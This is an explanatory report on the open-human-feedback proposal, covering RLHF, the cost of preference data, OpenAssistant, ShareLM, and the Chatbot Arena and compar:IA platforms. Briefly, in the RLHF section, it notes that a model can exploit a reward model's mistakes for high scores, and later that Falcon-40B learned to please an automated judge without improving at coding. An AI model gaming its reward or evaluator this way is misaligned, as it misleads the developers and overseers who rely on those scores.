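# "The Future of Open Human Feedback": the case for community-built preference data

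## What the paper proposes, and why preference data is mostly private

In work on language models, human feedback is any signal from a person about how good a model's answer was, such as a vote between two answers, a rating, a correction or a remark in the chat. Developers use it to turn a system that continues text into one that answers questions in a way people find helpful and safe. AI companies keep most of this feedback private. In *The future of open human feedback*, Don-Yehiya, Burtenshaw and colleagues (2025) ask what it would take to gather it openly, in a shared store that any model builder could use.

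The paper has 20 authors, with Shachar Don-Yehiya first and Leshem Choshen last. It came out as a preprint in August 2024 and in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in June 2025. This account of the proposal is based on the paper's published abstract.

### From a vote to a trained model

After its first stage of training, a language model only predicts what text comes next. Nathan Lambert's online textbook, the RLHF Book, shows how two models continue a sentence about who was US president in 2006. Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model at that early stage, gave the name and then went on to governors, executive orders and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, an Allen Institute for AI model with further training, answered in two sentences.

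Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is one part of that further training. The classic recipe comes from InstructGPT, an OpenAI model of 2022. Once the model can follow instructions at all, it goes like this:

1. The model produces two answers to the same prompt.
2. A person reads both and picks the better one. Records of such choices are preference data.
3. Developers train a second model, the reward model, on many of these records, so that it learns to score the answers people chose above the ones they passed over.
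4. The first model writes answers to more prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the first model towards answers that score well.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the InstructGPT paper, also penalizes the model for drifting far from its starting point. Without this penalty, the model can exploit the reward model's mistakes to get a high score.

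The third step needs a bridge between votes, which are comparisons, and scores, which are numbers. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a piece of statistics from 1952. As Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, sets it out, each answer has a hidden positive strength p, and a judge prefers A to B with probability p_A / (p_A + p_B). If we write each strength as the exponential of a score r, this becomes:

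P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Suppose the reward model scores A one point higher than B. Then exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1/1.37 is about 0.73, so the model predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of three points gives about 95%. Only the gap matters, so scores of 5 and 4 give the same prediction as scores of 1 and 0.

Training then calculates a penalty for each record, equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the person's actual choice. With our one-point gap, the penalty is about 0.31 if the person picked A and 1.31 if the person picked B. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the total penalty, which raises the scores of the responses people picked relative to the ones they rejected.

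A vote records only which of two answers the voter preferred, and both may be wrong. Lambert adds in *Lecture 8* that this single score reflects helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste, as well as the annotator's culture and the voting interface. This is a large part of why it matters who votes.

### Why companies hold most of it

Human preference data is expensive. Lambert estimates in *Synthetic Data & Distillation* that a single human preference in 2026 costs about $1 or more, sometimes above $10, while a language model's judgement costs less than a cent. Developers mostly buy the data from vendors that manage large workforces of annotators. According to Lambert in *Preference Data*, a smaller contract costs about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over about six weeks. The buyer and vendor spend the first weeks sorting out the instructions, and the buyer can expect to throw away much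 of the early data. By week four or five, the data should be visibly improving the model. A team whose training setup isn't working by then keeps receiving comparisons it can make little use of.

Google, one of the biggest buyers, planned to pay the vendor Scale AI about $200 million in 2025 for human-labelled training data, according to a Reuters story published by Ada Derana, *Google, Scale AI’s largest customer, plans split after Meta deal* (2025). A company that spends this much has an obvious reason to keep the data private. Even a buyer who wanted to publish might not be allowed to, since the default contract terms often prohibit open release, as Lambert notes.

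Competition also keeps preference data private. Lambert reports that leading labs treat it as an advantage to protect. The vendors' customers worry about leaks too, since they often give annotators proprietary data and prototype products to work on. In June 2025 Meta took a 49% stake in Scale AI, and Google planned to stop using Scale. Five unnamed sources told Reuters that Meta's rivals feared exposing their research priorities. OpenAI also left, but its case is weaker evidence because a company spokesperson said that OpenAI had begun winding down the work before the deal and wanted more specialized data than Scale could provide (Metz, 2025, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*).

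Companies with popular chatbots also collect material from their users for free and keep it private. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) read the privacy policies of six US developers for *User Privacy and Large Language Models* and found that all six appear to train on users' chats by default. Some keep the chats indefinitely. The policies don't show how much useful feedback the companies get from them, but outside model builders have no comparable source.

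### Preference data goes stale

Even if a company published all its preference data, other developers might benefit less than they hoped, because such data seems to work best when it is *on-policy*, meaning that people judged answers from the model being trained or a closely related model. Models differ in their phrasing and typical mistakes, so votes on one model's answers can be a poor guide to improving another. Lambert considers on-policy data necessary but says the need for it is not well documented.

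*CroCo* (2026) provides the most direct comparison. EuroLLM-9B, a multilingual model, came out ahead in 10 of 14 settings when it was trained on preferences between its own answers. When the answers came from a different model, aya-3B, its scores rose at most 1.7 points over the baseline and often stayed flat or fell slightly.

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik and colleagues (2025) trained the same starting model with 17 different reward models and found a related mismatch. Decent reward models produced about equally good results if they shared the starting model's lineage and had learned from similar prompts. Without that match, results dropped significantly, even for reward models that topped the benchmark. This support is indirect because it concerns where the reward model came from more than whose answers people judged.

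On-policy data isn't always better. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025), Llama-3 did better with on-policy data in every setting, but the smaller Phi-2 got slightly worse with it, particularly when it had no earlier on-policy training. The benefit seems to depend on the model and the stage of training. Still, votes on 2024 models are probably less useful to someone training a model in 2026, so somebody has to keep collecting new votes for a shared pool.

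### The nearest thing to an open dataset

Lambert judges in *Preference Data* that, as of 2026, no open model has fully open human preference data released with its collection methods, though the lecture says "very few" do. The nearest case is NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which releases 40,476 comparisons under a licence that allows commercial use and describes in detail how they were collected.

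The prompts came from two public collections of real users' chats, and 17 models wrote the answers. Two vendors, Scale AI and Translated, supplied over 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. Annotators for the specialist parts needed a relevant degree, experience as software engineers or fluency in the language. Three to five people independently compared each pair of answers on a six-point scale, from the first being much better to the second being much better, and justified their choice in a sentence or two. The researchers then kept the three judgements that agreed most and discarded pairs where even those were far apart. Reward models trained on the result beat the best earlier ones by about 10 percentage points on two benchmarks.

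Companies can publish useful data of this kind, but NVIDIA paid for this set, chose the tasks and decided who qualified. The answers come from models that were popular in August 2024, and the multilingual part covers 13 widely used languages, with Chinese at 30%. Many languages other than English have little public data, a gap that *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on a French government voting platform, aims to fill.

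### An ecosystem built on feedback loops

Don-Yehiya and colleagues look for practices that have worked in communities that already run large projects on contributions from many people. They draw on three models of collaboration, named but not defined in the abstract. In the usual senses of the terms, peer production is volunteers building a common resource and dividing the work among themselves, as Wikipedia's editors do. Open source is programmers publishing code under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. Citizen science is members of the public gathering or sorting observations for research, as in a national bird count.

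The paper then surveys current approaches to the main challenges for open human feedback and offers recommendations for each. It ends with the components that a sustainable open ecosystem would need. The central component is feedback loops between users and specialized models, in which users' feedback improves a model and the better model gives them a reason to keep contributing. These loops are meant to bring together a varied community of model trainers and feedback providers, who in turn support a general open feedback pool.

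For example, nurses might use a small model that drafts ward notes. They would correct its drafts because they want better ones next month, and the model's maintainers would get feedback they could never have afforded to buy. A copy would go into the general pool, where someone building a quite different model could use it.

This design is attractive because it gives contributors something back. A general pool helps each contributor only a little, so people have little reason to add to it, whereas the nurses can see their own tool improve. But while the loop gives users a reason to send feedback to the people who train their model, it gives those people much less reason to share it, and companies in the same position keep theirs. The nurses' corrections are also on-policy only for their own model, so everyone else who uses the pool gets feedback on a different model's answers.

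### Five premises

The proposal can work only if people contribute without pay, the contributors are varied enough, the data stays open and current, the data improves models, and its maintainers can protect it from abuse. These five conditions are this report's breakdown, not the paper's, but each can be tested against evidence.

The record of volunteer projects such as OpenAssistant and ShareLM is the obvious evidence on whether people will give feedback without pay. How many contributors keep coming back matters as much as how many join, because the pool of feedback has to stay current.

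Commercial practice sets a low standard for variety among annotators. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, point out that many preference judgements come from very small groups. For example, Peking University hired 28 annotators to build a well-known safety dataset. An open call can easily recruit more people, but Ziems and colleagues warn that it tends to attract researchers, AI enthusiasts and people in industrialized countries, so a much larger crowd may still be lopsided.

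Projects that start open may not stay that way. Hosting costs money, and a large collection of votes is valuable to AI companies. Chatbot Arena, for example, is a public voting site that began at a university and is now a business.

Whether open data would improve models enough depends on how it compares with the cheap alternative, which is to have a language model choose the better response. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compared human and synthetic data on equal budgets, at an estimated $1.30 for a human comparison (labour only) and one to two cents for a synthetic one. On general helpfulness, synthetic data brought most of its improvement within the first few hundred dollars and then levelled off. Human data from HelpSteer3 did very little at those budgets, where even $1,000 bought only 769 comparisons. But it kept improving the models as it grew, and at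 $13,000, or 10,000 comparisons, it passed the best synthetic result for two of the three base models.

Much of human feedback's disadvantage here comes from its price, which volunteers would lower. A few hundred dollars buys tens of thousands of synthetic helpfulness pairs, so 10,000 human votes did about as well as a larger number of machine ones. For summarization, free votes wouldn't have closed the gap. Human data was still behind at 10,000 comparisons, while $100 of synthetic data, roughly 5,000 pairs, had already delivered most of its benefit. Banerjee and colleagues used a language model to pick the winners, and human readers might have chosen differently. They also found that one widely used human dataset did much worse than another, even after standard cleaning, so a large set of human votes won't necessarily be good enough.

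An open pool differs from a vendor's workforce most in how easily it can be abused. A vendor can screen its annotators, and NVIDIA's researchers could spot a stray vote because several people had judged the same pair. Ordinary chat usually yields one person's reaction to one answer, with no second opinion to check it against. Careless votes therefore get through easily, as do votes from people who want to steer the models trained on the pool.

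## What volunteer projects achieved: OpenAssistant and ShareLM

Two projects have tested whether people will give feedback without pay. OpenAssistant's volunteers wrote and judged whole conversations by hand. The project drew thousands of them in early 2023 and closed before the end of the year. ShareLM, a project of three people who co-wrote "The Future of Open Human Feedback", asks users only to install a browser plugin and keep chatting as usual. It is still running in 2026, with a few dozen users.

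### How OpenAssistant divided the work

OpenAssistant's founders wanted an open alternative to ChatGPT and needed example conversations to train it. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a website where some volunteers wrote the user's messages and others wrote the assistant's. A message could get several replies, so each conversation grew into a tree with the opening prompt at its root, and any path down from the root reads as an ordinary chat.

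The website cut this work into small tasks and handed them out one at a time. Nobody had to see a conversation through, so the project could use the work of people who soon lost interest. A tree grew like this:

1. A volunteer wrote an opening prompt. So many people wanted to do this that the site held a lottery to decide which prompts would go forward.
2. Other volunteers checked the prompt for spam and unsuitable content, and the site dropped it if it failed.
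3. Volunteers replied as the assistant, and others wrote follow-ups as the user. Playing the assistant took more effort, because the guidelines asked for facts from credible sources, but many volunteers said they enjoyed it most.
4. Other volunteers labelled the new messages in the same way and could rate them on five-point scales for quality, creativity, politeness and so on.
5. Volunteers put competing assistant replies to the same message in order, from best to worst.

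The published settings aim for nine messages per tree, with three reviews of each reply and at least three rankings.

Rankers often disagreed, so the project used ranked pairs, a method from voting theory, to merge their rankings. For every two replies, the method counts how many people preferred each one. It then accepts these results from strongest to weakest, skipping any that contradict those already accepted. Suppose two people rank three replies A, B, C and a third ranks them B, A, C. All three put A and B above C, so those results are accepted first. A beats B by two votes to one, so the final order is A, B, C. If the majorities form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the method skips the weakest of the three results.

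Volunteers earned points for each task, which moved them up daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards. The scoring rewarded quality as well as quantity. An assistant reply earned more than a prompt, but many of its points came only if other people later ranked it highly, and volunteers lost points for spam.

Moderators had their own leaderboard, the Trollboard, which listed users by the complaints and down-votes against them and helped a small team find the worst offenders among thousands. The team searched for giveaway phrases such as "as a large language model" and banned people who pasted in ChatGPT's answers, though Kilcher and colleagues accept that some machine-written text got through.

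### What the volunteers produced

OpenAssistant's first release, in April 2023, came from over 13,500 volunteers, who completed more than 625,000 tasks in about three months. It holds 161,443 messages in 35 languages, with 461,292 quality ratings. Models wrote about 8,600 of the messages and people wrote the rest.

Only 10,968 of OpenAssistant's 66,497 conversation trees were complete, but these contained 57% of all the messages. Another 52,159 trees consisted of a single prompt still waiting to be picked by lottery for replies. Contributors submitted far more prompts than the project could use, so it had to steer them towards other tasks.

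Volunteers completed about 46 tasks each on average, but a small number of heavy users supplied much of the data. Kilcher and colleagues warn that the dataset probably over-represents those users' values and interests. In a survey of 270 contributors, 89.1% identified as male and the median age was 26. The project recruited the respondents through its Discord server, so they are probably more typical of its most active volunteers than of all 13,500.

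Publicity also affected who contributed. English dominates the dataset, as one would expect from a project that began among English-speaking programmers. Spanish comes second because well-known figures in the Spanish-speaking machine learning community promoted the site. New contributors arrived in surges around when YouTube videos about the project came out.

Over 95% of the people who answered the survey said they were glad to have contributed, and 62% found the tasks enjoyable, though 41% found them repetitive. About 40% had never contributed to a community project before. These results are decent evidence that unpaid people will do such work and like it, but poor evidence that they will keep doing it, because anyone who had already stopped contributing was unlikely to see the survey.

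OpenAssistant's final dataset, *Open Assistant Conversations Dataset Release 2 (OASST2)*, covers 16 January to 5 November 2023 and holds 208,584 messages. The site gained roughly 1,900 messages a day up to the April release and about 230 a day from then until November. Some volunteers may have moved on to rating and ranking, which a count of messages misses, and the site stopped asking for new prompts in a language once that language's lottery queue was full. Even so, an eightfold drop suggests that many early writers didn't stay.

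By then the volunteers could already see some results from their work. LAION, the non-profit that hosted the project, had released the dataset and the first models, and had invited people to chat with the models. This was an early, rough version of the feedback loop in the open-feedback proposal, but contributions still fell. It was a weak test of the proposal, though, because the OpenAssistant models were general chatbots competing with ChatGPT, whereas the proposal relies on specialized models that users would have more reason to improve.

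### What the data did for models

OpenAssistant's developers fine-tuned existing models on the volunteers' written replies and trained reward models on the rankings for use in RLHF. The table gives the scores that Kilcher and colleagues report for two versions of Meta's LLaMA-30B and for the ChatGPT of the time.

| Model | Vicuna Elo | OpenAI Evals | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-30B, fine-tuned | 979 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
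| LLaMA-30B, with RLHF | 1068 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 1110 | 0.87 | 0.72 |

To compute the Vicuna Elo score, a language model judge compares answers from different models. Elo is the Bradley–Terry formula on another scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The RLHF version leads by 89 points, so the judge should prefer its answers about 63% of the time. But on HumanEval, which tests whether a model can write short working programs, RLHF lowered the score from 0.20 to 0.15.

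InstructGPT had improved much more uniformly with RLHF. Kilcher and colleagues suspect that this is partly because OpenAI's annotators ranked answers from the model in training, while OpenAssistant's volunteers ranked replies that other people had written. The project was already collecting those rankings for quality control, so it reused them. A reward model that has learned to tell careful volunteers from careless ones may be bad at scoring a language model's mistakes. This is an extreme case of the on-policy problem, since the feedback didn't concern a model's answers at all. The explanation remains a hypothesis, which the project planned to test by collecting rankings of its own models' answers.

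Fine-tuning on the written replies also had mixed results. LLaMA-30B scored slightly higher than an untuned model twice its size on standard language tests, but Pythia-12B, a smaller open model, slipped from 60.33 to 60.28. Falcon-40B, trained only on the top-ranked conversations, beat ChatGPT on Vicuna Elo by 1192 to 1110 but scored 0.09 on HumanEval, a coding test. That training apparently taught it to write answers the Vicuna judge preferred, but did not make it good at coding.

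### Why OpenAssistant closed

Yannic Kilcher, the project's founder, announced the shutdown in a video on 24 October 2023. According to Willison's *OpenAssistant is Completed*, the team considered the project a success because other developers had used the dataset in training. But the team could no longer justify the overhead of running the infrastructure and moderation teams.

The site's design made some of that burden unavoidable because several people had to check each new message. The first release has nearly three ratings per message. Software could not take over much of the moderators' job. When Kilcher and colleagues ran an automatic toxicity detector over the messages, those that moderators or reviewers had removed scored higher on average than those they had kept, but still very low. People also removed messages for factual errors and bad grammar, which a toxicity detector won't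 catch. The volunteers worked for free, but the project relied on companies to donate computing power, with Redmond AI providing it for training and Stability AI and Hugging Face for running the models.

Developers kept using OpenAssistant's data after the project ended. The final release has 13,854 complete trees and a permissive licence, but nobody has added to the collection since November 2023. *ReSURE* (2025), a paper on fine-tuning models for longer conversations, lists OpenAssistant among its datasets, and NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.data.hf_datasets.oasst* includes a function that downloads the older April 2023 export. Human-written replies don't depend on any particular model, so they may stay useful longer than votes on a 2023 chatbot would.

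### ShareLM and its few dozen users

ShareLM avoids most of this work by collecting chats people would have had anyway. *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) describes a Chrome extension that needs no account or login. When the user opens a supported chat site, a banner shows that the plugin is recording and offers a button to stop it.

The plugin stores each conversation on the user's computer for 24 hours, during which the user can give it a thumbs up or down, or delete it. The plugin then uploads the conversation to a server, where a script removes names, addresses, phone numbers and similar details. The researchers also check the data by hand before each release. Rating is optional, so the only feedback on many chats may be what occurs naturally in the conversation, such as a user's complaint about an answer.

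The ShareLM collection holds over 2.3 million conversations with more than 40 models. Most came from existing public datasets, which the researchers converted to a common format, rather than through the plugin. WildChat, one of these datasets, has over a million conversations with ChatGPT, and another large part of the collection comes from Chatbot Arena. The researchers left out OpenAssistant because people had written both sides of its conversations.

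In the ShareLM paper, Don-Yehiya and colleagues give no separate count for the plugin, and say only that its number of users is "still not large". Listings of the extension bear this out:

- The Chrome Web Store's *ShareLM* page showed 20 users for the version of August 2024.
- Chromeboard's *Sharelm Share Your Chat C* page has 44 users for a version dated 23 March 2026.
- ExtScope's *ShareLM* page had 35 users on 6 June 2026, three fewer than a month earlier.

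*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), a study of long conversations, gives one clue to how much these users have contributed. It used 150 ShareLM chats from the ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude websites, identified by web address. The plugin records web addresses, so these chats probably came through it. If so, its users have contributed at least 150 fairly long conversations. The true figure could be much higher, though it would still be tiny next to 2.3 million.

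The plugin isn't hard to use. Ten people tried it for the ShareLM paper and, on average, rated the installation 4.8 out of 5 and their first experience of using it 4.7. Half of them used the popup window to rate or delete some of their conversations. This trial can't show how many users would still have the plugin a month later, or how many people would install it without being asked.

At first, the plugin supported only two interfaces, both mainly for open models. The ten participants rated how often they used open models at 2.7 on average, on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (all the time), so the plugin would have missed many of their conversations. The 2026 study suggests that it now covers the big commercial chatbots, but it still has very few users.

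ShareLM also gives its contributors little in return. OpenAssistant had points, leaderboards and a busy chat server, while ShareLM users mostly get the knowledge that they helped. ShareLM's researchers planned to show users how many conversations they had contributed. *MonitrLLM* (2026), a paper on evaluating models with the communities that use them, argues more broadly that large-scale collections treat conversations as generic data and mostly leave out community governance and communities' own ideas of success.

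Paying contributors is an obvious way to give them more. Open WebUI, which makes a chat interface for models, opened a waitlist for users willing to sell chats they choose. It had not announced any rates because it was still signing up enough people to match with paid requests.

### ShareGPT depended on someone else's website

ShareGPT collected far more conversations than the ShareLM plugin seems to have, without asking anyone to help research. People used the browser extension because it turned a ChatGPT conversation into a public link they could share with friends. *New ShareGPT Tool Turns ChatGPT Conversations into Sharable Links* (2022) reports more than 4,500 uses within days of its launch that December. ShareGPT eventually collected over 400,000 conversations, by the ShareLM researchers' count, and about 90,000 of them became a public dataset.

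This motive affects what a dataset contains. *sharetrawl*, a 2026 collection of publicly shared chats, cautions that people share what is "interesting, impressive, funny, or outrageous". A dull exchange in which a model got a tax question slightly wrong is less likely to appear, although it might be more useful for training.

ShareGPT's button sat inside a page that OpenAI controlled. The extension was last updated in June 2023, according to the Chrome Web Store's *ShareGPT* page, and reviewers on ExtScope's *ShareGPT* page complained from that September that it had stopped working. One wrote in December 2024 that the share button no longer appeared in ChatGPT. OpenAI also offers its own share links (*ChatGPT Shared Links FAQ*), so users have less need of an outside tool. ShareGPT's developer announced, in a notice reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, that maintenance had ended and that the API, which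 let other programs fetch the chats, had closed. The notice gives no reason, and there is no sign that OpenAI ordered the closure.

Any redesign of OpenAI's chat page could break ShareGPT unless somebody updated the extension. ShareLM has the same weakness because it finds the conversation by looking for particular elements in the page. It supports several sites, so one redesign won't stop all contributions, but a small research team has to keep up with more sites. Installation figures may not reveal a breakdown. ShareGPT still had about 30,000 users in July 2026, long after people began reporting that it didn't work.

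### Contributors can't fully take data back

ShareLM users have full control of a conversation only during the first 24 hours. Removing the plugin later doesn't remove chats already uploaded. Users can ask the researchers to delete them, but the terms of use warn that somebody has very likely saved a copy of any released version. The *Dataset Card for ShareGPT90K*, for example, still offers ShareGPT conversations from a repository that remained available after the service's API shut down.

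The maintainers of *sharetrawl* have a stricter system for their 244,484 conversations, some of which come from an earlier collection, *ShareChat* (2025). When someone asks them to remove a chat, they leave it out of the next weekly release and erase the older versions from the repository. They also manually approve each user of the dataset, who must promise not to share the data and to delete any chat when notified. The system still depends on users keeping these promises, and it makes the dataset much less open. Anyone may copy and republish OpenAssistant's data, so its maintainers cannot know whom to notify if a volunteer changes their mind.

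## What public platforms show about who contributes and who benefits

ShareLM collects donated chats, while an arena gives visitors free use of language models, including some that normally cost money. A visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer side by side, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. The site then uses the votes to rank the models, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula.

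Far more people accept this offer than install a research plugin. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, began at UC Berkeley in 2023. Its chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, says in *$100M in eight months* that by mid-2026 it had over 10 million monthly visitors and 82 million votes. An arena's votes also stay current because the site keeps adding new models.

Model builders outside a platform benefit only if they can get its data. Arena, now a company, publishes a small part of its data, while compar:IA, an arena run by the French government, publishes nearly everything.

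### Who received Chatbot Arena's data

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) audited Chatbot Arena using records of 2 million head-to-head comparisons, which covered 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. From each developer's share of the comparisons, the paper estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%. It estimated that 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had together received 29.7%.

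Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They began investigating the site after one of those models seemed to appear in too few battles. One of the eight, Sara Hooker, also co-wrote "The Future of Open Human Feedback". The paper discloses Cohere's place on the leaderboard, and Arena published a point-by-point reply, so readers can compare both accounts of most disputed claims.

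A developer that runs its own model receives every prompt Chatbot Arena sends to that model. If another company hosts the model, the developer can ask Chatbot Arena for only 20% of the data involving it. The prompts arrive before anyone has voted, so the big companies automatically collected mainly a record of what people ask, while the site held the votes.

Arena replied that open models accounted for 40.9% of the total, and that the audit had missed open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma. It was disputing a much lower figure, 8.9% in the paper, which covers only 41 "fully open-source" models. Singh and colleagues had put Llama and Gemma in a separate open-weight group, based on their licences. The two groups add up to 38.6%, so the two sides nearly agree on how often open models appeared. But a model's developer doesn't necessarily get the data from its battles. Other companies host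 many open models, so the models' developers probably received less data than either total suggests.

Some models also appeared much more often than others. A single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's battles, while the peak for Reka, a small startup, was 3.3%. Arena says it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give users a better experience. This is a reasonable defence, but it points to a problem with the exchange itself. People come to use the best models, so the site has to offer those models, and their owners get most of the prompts.

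Private testing adds to the imbalance. Developers can test unreleased models on the site under code names, and each extra version brings in more prompts. In Cohere's trial, its share of prompts rose from 5.9% with one version to 19.4% with three. Singh and colleagues traced 27 private versions to Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release and found none from academic labs. They concluded that the site had an unstated policy of favouring certain companies. Arena points out that it published its rules on pre-release testing in March 2024. It says any developer may test as many versions as the site can handle, and that it had tested nine for Cohere in 2025. Even under the same rule, though, a company with 27 versions to test gets more data than a university group with one.

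A company that tests many versions can also publish only the highest-scoring one. Votes are noisy, so the highest of several scores tends to be too high even if the versions are equally good. The size of this effect is unclear. Singh and colleagues' paper reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions in one passage, but about 50 points from testing 20 in another. Arena objects that the researchers chose the simulation's spread of scores arbitrarily. It estimates the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and says the gain shrinks as new votes come in.

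Cohere also entered two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052. Arena correctly says this gap is within the normal margin of error, but a company that can keep the higher score benefits from that error.

### Did the data make models better?

Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model with the same amount of training, drawing 0%, 30% or 70% of the examples from Chatbot Arena. They then compared each copy with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, using GPT-4o to pick the better answer. The win rate rose from 23.5% with no arena data to 42.7% with 30% and 49.9% with 70%.

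Arena objects that ArenaHard is a fixed test with no human votes, so the result doesn't show that a model would rise on the real leaderboard. Singh and colleagues answer that ArenaHard's rankings have a 98.6% correlation with the leaderboard's. This is a good reason to trust ArenaHard for ordinary models, but it may overstate the performance of a model that has just trained on the same kind of prompt.

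On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the three copies scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that arena data mostly teaches models to do well in the arena. MMLU is a poor test of that claim, because training on chats could make a model more helpful without improving its knowledge of school and university subjects.

A bigger limitation for an open feedback pool is that the copies learned from example answers, so the experiment provides some evidence about the value of the site's conversations but very little about that of its votes.

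Recent conversations are especially useful to anyone who wants to climb the leaderboard. About 7% of the prompts that Cohere received from the site in December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025, so a company with many of one month's prompts has already seen some of those its models will be tested on the next month.

Singh and colleagues recommend a limit on private versions, such as three at a time per developer. Dominguez-Olmedo (2025), in *How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?*, argues that limits would let the big companies keep the data they already have, and that those companies can buy more elsewhere. He proposes that the site release all its data, so that every developer could train on the same data. This would turn the arena into something close to the proposed open pool, but the site would be giving away data it was about to build a business on.

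### Arena becomes a business

Arena became a company in April 2025 and launched a paid service that September. The service provides AI developers and other businesses with detailed analyses of how models perform, based on feedback from the site's users, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (2026). Arena raised $150 million in January 2026. It raised another $200 million in October at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to HedgeCo's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

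Arena's annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from $30 million in December 2025 to more than $100 million by June 2026. According to The Next Web, Angelopoulos told TechCrunch that customers pay for what they use, so the revenue may not recur as subscriptions would. He also said that Arena competes "for the same dollar" as Scale AI and other annotation vendors. In other words, developers now pay for insights from volunteers' votes out of the same budgets that pay for annotators.

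The public gets much less of the data. LMArena's *Fueling the World's Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform* (2026), which announced the company's January funding, reports 50 million votes since the previous May and 145,000 openly released battle records, about 0.3% of the number of votes. Arena had also released data before then, including the outcomes of 1.9 million battles without their prompts and about 100,000 battles with prompts.

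Under the April 2026 policy in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), Arena releases "a fraction of the data". It also shares conversations with developers who test unreleased models, to help them improve those models. The policy includes some changes that Arena promised after the audit, such as a public list of retired models and a "preliminary" label on scores that include votes from before a model's release. Developers can still test several versions and withdraw them without publishing a score.

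Arena says anyone can audit the leaderboard with the public data, but Singh and colleagues found that earlier releases left out private battles. To count the private model versions, they had to collect battles from the live site and ask the unnamed models who had made them.

Selling evaluations pays for a service that volunteers can use for free, and OpenAssistant closed partly because it couldn't keep covering that cost. But a large audience doesn't guarantee such income. Yupp, a rival arena, attracted over 1.3 million users and some paying AI labs but closed in March 2026 because it hadn't found a strong enough market, according to the Chinese news site IT之家 (*Arena公布AI评测榜变现成果，年度经常性收入突破6.8亿元人民币*, 2026).

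### compar:IA, a publicly funded arena

Chatbot Arena's users are disproportionately software developers, and Singh and colleagues cite a sample of 33,000 conversations that included dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. But French made up only 1.5% of one large public dataset from the site, so the French government built its own arena.

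*compar:IA* reports over 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes between the site's launch in October 2024 and 7 February 2026, with about 89% of the data in French. Users need no account and receive no pay, rankings or badges. They tick a box to consent to the reuse of their data, and after voting they learn which models they compared and roughly how much energy the answers used. The Ministry of Culture and the state's digital affairs directorate fund the project. It relied at first on computing credits from companies including Google and Microsoft, but now pays for its own model use.

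compar:IA doesn't sell its data, so it can publish almost all of it. In its January announcement, Arena reported about 200 times as many votes as compar:IA had collected, but fewer openly released records than compar:IA had votes. The compar:IA team describes its work as in line with the open-feedback proposal and cites Don-Yehiya and colleagues' paper.

The team also treats the lack of rewards as a sign that people take part spontaneously. This inference is less convincing for schools, where teachers may choose the site for their pupils. Pix, a French platform for teaching digital skills, has added compar:IA to its AI course, and the team expects over 1.5 million students to use it through the course in 2026. Science, technology and education already account for nearly a third of the topics.

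It is hard to tell who has benefited from compar:IA's published data. On one of the two sites that host it, 778 people had asked for access by February 2026. The team surveyed such users in October 2025, and eight of the 25 who replied mentioned training models. The survey gives no evidence that compar:IA's votes have improved a model. Other people may have used the copy on the government's data site, which doesn't require a request.

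### Privacy and licences limit open data

compar:IA withholds about 5% of conversations for privacy. A language model checks each one for personal data, and if it finds any, the team leaves out the whole conversation along with its votes. Blanking out names would save more data, but it can miss identifying details or change the meaning. Researchers can apply to see the unfiltered set.

Openness probably harms the project more by discouraging some conversations altogether. Users know their prompts may become public, so they are reluctant to enter confidential work, and the *compar:IA* team says law, healthcare and internal administration are thinly covered. This is a problem for the specialized models in the open-feedback proposal, since the nurses in the earlier example could hardly put real ward notes into a public pool. The team suggests separate arenas for professionals, with selected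 users and stricter access, but the data from these arenas would be less open.

Licences also limit how people can use the data. The French state's open licence covers the datasets, but people may use answers from proprietary models and some open-weight ones only for analysis and evaluation, not for training. In February 2026, 29 of the site's 104 models were proprietary. If the site drew its pairs at random, about 48% would include at least one proprietary model. The true share of pairs with a restricted answer depends on which models the site has shown, and restricted open-weight models would raise it.

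This makes many votes hard to use, because training on a preference normally requires the text of both answers. A developer could keep the prompts and have its own model write new answers, which would also make the data on-policy, but people would then have to vote on the new answers.

### What it takes to get a balanced group

compar:IA doesn't record its users' age, profession or education, so nobody can adjust the votes to match the French population. The team believes that users lean towards people already interested in AI, much as OpenAssistant's contributors did. Researchers who want to know whose preferences they have collected usually recruit and pay people.

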